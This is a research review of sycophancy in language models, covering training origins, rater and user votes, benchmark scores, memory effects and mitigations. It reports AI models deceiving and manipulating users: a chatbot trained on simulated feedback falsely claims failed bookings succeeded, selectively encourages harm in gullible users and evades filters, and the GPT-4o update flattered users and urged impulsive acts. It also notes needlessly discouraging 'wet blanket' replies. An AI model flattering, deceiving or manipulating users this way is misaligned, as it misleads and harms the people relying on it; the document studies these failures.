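Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly just reached, then measured how much more often it abandoned the verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In most lines, this tendency existed before fine-tuning. It rose or fell by a median of 11 percentage points between the base model and the final one.

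In OLMo 3, the tendency jumped late in the base model's training, when the developers added examples of instructions and answers. Some base models have therefore been trained on material that people associate with fine-tuning, which makes it harder to tell which stage caused the tendency.

Later training had a clearer effect on which verdicts a model gave up. Huang and Cai tested two chatbots built from the same base model on a story whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. One chatbot had a 12% chance of abandoning its verdict after a neutral remark and a 94% chance after the user disagreed. For the other, the chances were 49% and 60%. In models that had gone through fine-tuning and then preference training, the checkpoint after preference training usually predicted most of the final pattern. So preference training can affect which users get a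 candid answer even when it barely changes the average score.

### Amplification without being the main source

Shapira and colleagues explain theoretically how preference training changes an existing tendency, while Yang and colleagues use checkpoints to measure how strong that tendency is beforehand. Preference training can have a strong effect but raise the score only slightly if the score is already high. On the Perez test, Tülu 3's score rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, which doubled the odds of agreement. The same change in odds would take a model that agrees 30% of the time to about 47%. The comparison is rough because each score averages over many questions with different starting points.

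The falls in Yang and colleagues' table are also consistent with the theory. Preference training should reduce agreement when corrections earn more reward than agreement does, as they did on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested. Removing all bias from the preference data would stop this kind of amplification, but the model would keep any sycophancy it had learned earlier.

### What open models can't show about users' votes

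The results from these models provide little evidence about products that learn from their own users. Much of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or from a fixed rule about which model's reply was better, so it can't show what happens when people judge reviews of their own work. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o update added users' votes to the reward.

Approval may also have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data. An open model that learned to flatter by imitating such text would do so after fine-tuning, even if the habit began with people's votes on the commercial models' answers.

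The strength of the training also matters, but companies rarely publish it. A commercial chatbot may go through many updates, and their effects can add up. In the idealised formula, two rounds at β = 1 with the same reward raise agreement from 30% to 54% and then to 76%, the same final level as one round at β = 2. Small gains in a single round of open training therefore don't rule out large ones in a product that is repeatedly trained on votes.

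A direct test would have people judge replies to their own prompts, have strangers judge the same replies, and train two copies of the same model, one on each set of choices. If the model trained on the prompt writers' choices endorsed more false beliefs, that would support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, regardless of how much of the sycophancy was already present in both copies before this training.

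## What paid raters and users reward when they vote

A rougher comparison is already possible because researchers have collected votes from different kinds of judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public sets of preference data. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, the crowdworkers who played the user also judged the replies. In Chatbot Arena, real users of an open website voted on which of two replies to a message, usually from different models, was better. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values, and had them choose among four replies at a time.

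Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to know whether people tend to prefer the reply that agrees with the user more. They took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset, kept those in which the user made a claim, and had an AI grader score each reply for agreeableness from 0 to 6. Suppose the author of the meal-kit plan claims that every subscriber will renew. A flat denial scores 0, and a question about how many have renewed so far scores 2. A revenue forecast that quietly assumes full renewal scores 4 or 5, and an open endorsement scores 6. The main measure is:

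gap = share of pairs where the preferred reply is more agreeable − share where it is less agreeable

The gap would be about zero if agreeableness had nothing to do with people's choices.

| Judges | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Real users (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
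| Annotators recruited for diverse values (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, crowdworkers and real users both preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, and the recruited annotators did so 52% of the time. All three figures are well below the 73% that produced the large shift in the muscle example. When ties are included, crowdworkers seem slightly fonder of agreement than real users, but only because their replies tied less often.

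### When the user is wrong

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so the grader also judged whether each claim was valid. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Crowdworkers | Real users | Recruited annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
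| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, and judges also had good reason to mark down some criticism. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected reply wrongly challenged the user, and in 2.2% only the preferred reply did. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn that agreement earns reward in general.

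The last row is more worrying. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid, real users strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, crowdworkers favoured it only slightly, and the recruited annotators tended to favour the less agreeable one. We'd expect this if people with a stake in a verdict reward the one they want.

But the difference nearly disappears on a stricter measure, which counts only replies that endorse a claim that needed challenging or fail to challenge it. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply had this fault in 10.9% of pairs and only the rejected reply in 8.8%, a gap of about two points. The gap was 2.3 points for the crowdworkers and 0.1 for the recruited annotators.

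### Why the three datasets don't isolate the judge

The last row doesn't isolate the effect of changing the judge, because almost everything else changed too. About 92% of the crowdworkers' examples involved factual claims and 13% involved moral or interpersonal ones, compared with 59% and 30% of the recruited annotators' examples. Chatbot Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who seemed closed to disagreement. Its users usually compared replies from two different models, so they might have picked the more agreeable reply because a better model wrote it.

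The figures for narrow categories are also uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a gap for any category with more than 100 pairs, but with so few pairs, chance alone could shift the gap by around 15 points either way.

The recruited annotators also sometimes favored agreement. Those in the United States preferred the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points when the user made an invalid factual claim, and by 7.0 points when the user made an invalid claim about their own actions or work. These results come from only 375 and 186 pairs, respectively, but they are evidence against the idea that recruiting people for diverse values is enough to produce candid judges.

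Real users didn't always favor agreement either. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed very open to disagreement, the gap in Chatbot Arena was −3.5. As the stakes of a claim went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among real users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. Perhaps crowdworkers were more willing to reward caution on serious topics because they usually had no personal stake in the answer. However, the grader inferred both openness and stakes from the conversation, and people who ask high-stakes questions may differ from other users in many ways.

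Paid raters with no stake in the verdict may still have biases unrelated to the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing working conditions could change which replies annotators reward. If one tired annotator chose a soothing reply over a useful one, other people's votes would soon outweigh that choice. But if the whole workforce were under the same strain, collecting more votes wouldn't correct the bias, and checking whether annotators agreed with each other wouldn't reveal it. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

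### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments in which they randomly assigned whether an AI took a person's side in a conflict.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The researchers adapted the disputes from forum posts like those in ELEPHANT, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't.

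Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the AI took the person's side.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
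| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on quality ratings was modest, about 9 to 15%. It was smaller than the 1.41 points by which NeurIPS authors favoured positive reviews, although those authors compared two reviews of the same paper, while each of these participants dealt with only one AI. The effect on people's opinion of their own conduct was at least about twice as large as the effect on quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after the less flattering advice, compared with 50% after the affirming advice.

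Many people described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have knowingly rewarded it for praising them. In the first experiment, giving the reply a warm rather than machine-like tone made no detectable difference to how far it changed people's opinion of their own conduct. In the second, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who were told an AI had, but it influenced their opinion of the conflict no more. If users mistake affirmation for fairness, asking them to vote for the most accurate reply instead of the most pleasant one may not change their votes much.

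The experiments compared the affirming AI with a disapproving one, with no neutral version, so the difference in quality ratings may partly reflect dislike of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took a neutral reply as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the affirming AI was presumably right some of the time. The experiments with imagined conflicts don't have this problem, and their effects were larger.

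### What training finds when it searches for votes

Even half a point on a rating scale can matter, because preference training pushes a model toward whatever kind of reply earns the most approval, which may be something no user had in mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, made an early attempt to find out where this leads. Repeatedly releasing a flawed chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they simulated the users with other language models. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

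The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from votes on single replies. The chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and KTO adjusted the chatbot based on those votes. The researchers repeated this with each new version until approval stopped rising.

They tried this in four situations:

- Users in something like therapy wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing.
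- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the error.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

In every case, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot began to encourage the drug user and to agree with even extreme political views. In the booking example, the simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed, though they never asked for deception. Training then favoured replies that claimed the booking had gone through, cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if nothing had happened.

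### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. As few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The trained chatbot gave harmful encouragement to that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

An example shows why so few votes were enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement and 980 reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. If the model can identify those 20 users from the conversation, it can encourage only them, give everyone else sound advice, and get all 1,000. The other 980 users' votes don't discourage this, because those users never see the harmful replies. A developer who watched the average would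 see approval rise from 98% to 100%.

In the experiment, each user's description included hints that they were either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or able to make up their own minds. The result still held when the descriptions differed in other ways, so the chatbot didn't need to be told who was gullible.

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so training can only favour what pleases annotators on average. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will vote. Crowdworkers who write the messages they judge, as in Anthropic's data, are closer to users in this respect.

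Williams and colleagues tried mixing in examples from safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change, and mixing in safety examples improved some scores even though the chatbot still encouraged harm.

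The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and used instructions to set what the simulated users would reward. They concede that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real users vote this way or how often a commercial chatbot would exploit them. It shows what happens to a model if such voters exist. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, developed similar behaviour in versions of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

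Later work with real users partly confirmed the simulation results. When Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions, the number of hearts rose by 28% in a live test. They also found that the model could game this signal, so they had to balance it against other goals. The problem was milder than in the simulations, but the Meta team also trained for helpfulness and safety, while Williams and colleagues mostly trained on votes alone.

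### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

The best-known case involving real votes is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a broader explanation in a longer account published on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including the new reward from users' votes, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

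Suppose the main signal scores a candid review of a business plan 1 point above a flattering one, and users' votes score the flattering one 2 points higher. If votes make up 20% of the reward, the candid review leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering one leads by 0.2. A developer could therefore add a useful signal, make only moderate changes and still end up rewarding flattery more than candour. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, or the results of training the same model without the votes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

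OpenAI relied on users' reactions a second time when it tested the new model before release. It gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their votes, their choices between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval is a weak check on a model trained for approval, because the trial and the training will both miss problems that users don't notice or don't mind.

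OpenAI nevertheless monitored user feedback, among other things, after the release, and within two days it had decided that the model was misbehaving. People may be better at spotting flattery when they think about a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, or read what it told somebody else, than when they judge a reply about themselves. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday, a day before it began to withdraw the update. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a launch, even when trials with users look good.

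### Reviewers that learn from accepted comments

A thumbs-up takes almost no effort, but some reactions to a review take work. Suppose a company trains an AI code reviewer on whether programmers change their code in response to its comments. The programmers are still judging reviews of their own work, but they have better reasons to be honest than the author of the meal-kit plan. They can often test whether a comment is right, and they may have to fix the program if it later breaks.

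The incentive here is to keep quiet about the code's worst faults more than to praise the code. Suppose programmers accept nine in ten comments about trivial matters, such as a badly named variable, but only three in ten warnings about design flaws, because those take a week to fix. A reviewer that posts equal numbers of each has an acceptance rate of 60%. It can raise that to 90% by no longer mentioning design, even if every warning was correct.

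Rewarding the total number of accepted comments instead would remove the penalty for warnings, but the easiest way to score well would then be to make many trivial comments. Neither version rewards a warning that a programmer wrongly rejects. To reward such warnings, a developer would need to find out later whether the flaw had caused a failure.

### How recent models score

Sycophancy remains common in models released in 2026, although the size of the problem depends heavily on the test. *FIGS* (2026), published in September, scores models in multi-turn conversations. In the table, a reply fails if it shows any degree of sycophancy, and the severe column counts only the worst of the four possible scores. The last column gives the failure rate with a prompt that stressed factual accuracy.

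| Model | Failed | Severe | Failed with factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 27% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 21% | 7% |

A few lines of instruction removed most of the sycophancy, so these models were evidently capable of candour. But *FIGS* also includes about 110 samples that test whether a model gives a user the support that the situation calls for. The factual prompt raised the failure rate on these from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Under another prompt, Gemini failed 24.9% of the sycophancy samples but only 0.9% of the support samples.

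Training can involve the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers who measure only sycophancy could mistake a more discouraging model for a more honest one.

Rankings also vary between tests. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) covers ten models' replies to people in conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adds that the same model can behave differently in its chat app and through the interface programmers use, so a laboratory score may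 not describe what ordinary users get.

It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking overall. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown worse. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports research by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts.

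Small details of a test can affect such results, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) argues about SycEval and its mixed rebuttals.

For someone who wants a review of their own work, excessive praise may matter more than agreement with false claims. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure it as:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if that is negative

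The praise warranted depends on the quality of the user's contribution and on how well someone like them would be expected to do. A child who gets a simple sum right deserves more praise than an engineer who does. Comparing the model's praise with the praise warranted measures leniency directly, because the quality of each contribution is set independently of the model's reply. Quality depends on whether the answer is correct in chemistry, economics and simple arithmetic, and is scored against a rubric in moral reasoning.

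By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers and 1.3% of economics answers, but 41.9% of moral arguments, and GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of moral arguments. The same Claude model wrongly agreed with fewer than 1% of the dubious claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own test, so a model that rarely agrees with false claims can still overpraise.

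People disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled some of the replies agreed only moderately with the researchers. But a difference of 40 percentage points between chemistry and moral reasoning is too large for taste alone to explain. A business plan is more like the moral arguments, since neither has an answer key.

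## What changes when the model can see the user's views

A chatbot can tailor a review to the user only if something shows what the user thinks or wants. The author of the meal-kit plan might call it excellent, mention having written it, or object to a harsh verdict. The chatbot may also have a stored profile of the author or a record of earlier conversations. Any of these can make the author an audience whose views or wishes are known.

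### Reviews of the same text

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the simplest cues on five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated each request with one added sentence. The sentence said that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the originals.

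The chatbots commented more positively when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it. Kindness alone wouldn't explain the harsher comments, so at least part of the effect was conformity. The effect of claiming authorship is harder to interpret because "I wrote this" states no opinion, but most authors presumably like their own work. The chatbots could have been kind to the author or conformed to the view they guessed the author held. The test included no authors who criticized their own work, and it measured how often the comments became more positive, not by how much.

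When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to factual answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%, even when they added "I'm really not sure".

### Stored profiles and earlier conversations

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, so a user can reveal a good deal without mentioning the work under review. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with an invented person from a public collection when it shouldn't. The models answered each message alone and then preceded by different kinds of context, including long conversations of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

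| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |

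The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The long technical text slightly reduced agreement, so length can't be the reason. A conversation with a different person also raised agreement, which means a match with the user's identity can't be the whole reason. Perhaps personal talk of any kind makes a sympathetic reply more likely.

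How open a user seemed to disagreement, judging from the message itself, was an even stronger cue. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed very open to it. The wording of these messages also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less clean than the one between profiles.

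The profile result has a weakness too, because the researchers wrote each message for a particular person, whose profile may have made a doubtful claim look more reasonable. Real profiles are also likely to have more gaps than these.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with real people. For two weeks, 38 American students took everyday questions to a chatbot, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. In each conflict, forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the writer was at fault in any way.

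| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of their effect. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead found a small fall after technical text, and neither experiment shows why the results differ. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced nonsense after many of the long conversations and the researchers had to leave those out.

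In a second test, two of the models explained American policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Giving the models a student's conversations made no clear difference on average. But when a model could infer the student's views accurately, its explanations moved toward those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. In the advice test, by contrast, how well the model understood the student's personality made no clear difference. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I wrong?" has probably already shown which answer they want.

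Batzner and colleagues warn that tests based on descriptions of the user may fail to distinguish sycophancy from personalisation. The warning applies to the policy explanations, because an explanation can suit its reader and still be accurate. It applies less to the advice, where there was an independent judgment that the writer had behaved badly.

### A remembered request for kindness or rigour

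Users can also reveal how they want to be treated without saying what they think of their work. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot remembers such a wish. In one set of conversations, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurts. In another, the user was upset that earlier feedback had let errors through. Five recent Claude models wrote notes on these conversations, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions where the models reviewed the user's work. Much of the material came from Sharma and colleagues' feedback tests.

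Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions after a request for kindness, up from 22.0% without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the weaker of two poems in 84.0% of pairs when the user had supposedly written it, up from 52.5%. Every model shifted toward the user's weaker poem, by 26 to 35 percentage points. The larger effect on poems makes sense, because finding mathematical errors depends less on taste.

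Requests for rigour had the opposite effect. Without notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With notes, Claude Fable 5 did so in 53.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 64.5%. When the user's poem was the stronger of a pair, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 24% of the time with notes, compared with 55% without them. Asking a chatbot to be tough can therefore make its reviews less accurate, even when the user wants the truth.

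The user had described one episode, but about 48% of the notes on kindness and 92% of those on rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. Recording the occasion along with the wish might help, but it may not be enough, because the models also overgeneralised from complete transcripts in a separate experiment on when to ask a user's permission.

### Whether it matters who will read the answer

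If a model flatters users because they are watching, it should become more candid when they aren't. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The user endorsed a plausible wrong answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it.

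The user's mistake had about the same influence in both cases. The models had processed the instruction, since they could identify who would see the answer and use that fact in a separate task where it earned points. The similar influence is what we'd expect if training has already built the habit into the model. However, the models were told in both versions that the score depended only on correctness, which could have weakened any tendency to seek approval. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for tactful wording.

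Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that a model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Models adopted the same wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. The user's role still matters a little, since the user had more influence than an unnamed third party. The researchers found no consistent evidence that overpraising a user's work has the same cause as accepting a false claim, so this explanation may not apply when a model reviews a user's work.

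### Hiding the user's side

The obvious remedy is to remove the cue. The person who wrote the meal-kit plan could delete the remark about being proud and submit the plan as somebody else's. Deleting the opinion would be better than attributing it to a friend, because models also shift their answers toward claims from third parties.

Telling the model to ignore the user's views while leaving them in the prompt works badly. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. The model always read both sides' accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" switched. Labeling a side as the user's raised the log-odds that GPT-4.1 would support it by 9.3 on average, enough to turn a 1% chance into 99%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open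 model, the increase was 16.1.

Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias without removing it. The instruction not to be sycophantic made the model favour the other party instead. Christian and Mazor compare this with hindsight bias in people, who also struggle to work out what they would have thought without a piece of information.

Unlike a person, a model can have a fresh copy of itself judge an edited version of the case. Christian and Mazor gave a copy the same two accounts labelled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed its verdict to the original model. This reduced the bias much more than instructions did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

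Christian and Mazor describe this as knowing sycophancy. A simpler possibility is that the original model combined the blind verdict with its own leaning, which already favoured the user. Either way, it would be safer to give the user the blind copy's review directly. The method takes extra time and computing power, and someone has to do the editing. When it was left to the models to request a blind verdict, they rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

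Editing a real review is harder than changing two labels. Suppose the author writes that subscribers will stay because they have all signed one-year contracts. That sentence supports the plan, but it also contains a fact that could overturn the reviewer's main objection. The author's background may matter too, since a teenager with a first plan and an experienced founder need different explanations. If an editor removes everything favourable to the author, the review will be unbiased but will no longer assess the plan the author wrote.

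### Training a model to ignore the cue

Developers can instead use *consistency training*, which trains a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had each model answer a question, then added a line saying the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to repeat its original response. The method needs no answer key because the training target is the model's own response.

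The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong answer, and how accurately they answered ordinary questions.

| Model | Avoided wrong answer, before | After | Ordinary accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

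The gains seem to come with almost no drawbacks in this test, where the user was always wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of the method to two small open models and also tested correct suggestions. On questions the models would otherwise have got wrong, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount the user without learning to recognize when the user was right.

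The method trains a model that gets a question wrong without help to repeat the same wrong answer after a correct hint. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the hint was right for 239 questions, but the target for one of the models disagreed with it on 144 of them. The researchers tried targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the training.

The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, hints came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Training with hints in several positions improved protection against hints at the end, but on one model it halved the protection against hints at the beginning.

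Larger models show a similar trade-off. In the tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 adopted answers from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggested answers were correct. A test that measured only resistance to the user would have missed this drawback.

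Gupta and colleagues point to a more selective approach, in which developers mix right and wrong hints equally and reward correct answers. Models trained this way keep their performance when the hint is right. However, developers need to know the correct answers, which they don't have for a business plan. For reviews, consistency training may be safest with bare opinions such as "I love this plan", which say little about quality, but it would be riskier with the contracts.

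### Where models depart from human conformity

Models and people both move toward views they can see, whether those views are favourable or not. Both can do so even with no prospect of facing the person who holds them, as some students did after reading a subordinate's high self-rating. Students became even more lenient when they expected to give feedback, whereas the prospect of a reply from the user added little to the models' errors.

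Asking a chatbot for its verdict first also seems to protect that verdict less than it would with a person. Stating an attitude first largely kept Tetlock's students from conforming, but chatbots often abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody had yet argued with the students.

Hiding the user's opinion may also help a model less than it helps a person. Tetlock's students thought more carefully when they didn't know their audience's views, but hiding the user's opinion from a model only removes that opinion's influence on the review and leaves any general leniency the model learned in training. A lenient model's scores would be more informative because they would again depend on the plan, but they would still be too high, like those of the reviewer who couldn't see the author's self-rating.

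## Holding evaluators to account for their method

The opinion of the person being judged can't always be hidden from the evaluator. A supervisor will usually find out, and someone who writes a plan may put essential facts in the same sentence as the praise. Another remedy is to leave the opinion visible and change what the evaluator has to answer for. Under process accountability, whoever judges the review of the meal-kit plan asks how the consultant worked out that the business would lose money, and doesn't reward or penalise the conclusion itself.

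The argument for judging evaluators on their method is that a consultant who knows the author loves the plan can tell which verdict will please, but not which calculations will withstand questions. If only the calculations count, the consultant gains nothing by agreeing with the author. However, the judge may have a favourite method as well as a favourite verdict, or may think any method sound if it leads to that verdict.

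### What changes when people must explain how they decided

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability by having people judge the attitudes of others. People who had to explain how they made their judgments used more of the information they were given, which helped only when the information was relevant. Outcome accountability made judgments vary more for reasons unrelated to the right answer.

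Patil and colleagues note that process accountability also made people's probability estimates better calibrated, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought a demand for accuracy was of little use because it contains no advice on how to be accurate. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter, in a passage quoted in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017).

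Other laboratory results mostly favour process accountability. Patil and colleagues list experiments in which it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project, more attentive when judging others, and more thorough in searching for information. But they also cite one in which it made people more easily swayed by decoys. A decoy is a poor option that makes a similar but slightly better one look attractive, perhaps by giving people an easy reason to choose it. A consultant might rate the meal-kit plan too highly after seeing an earlier draft that was worse in every way.

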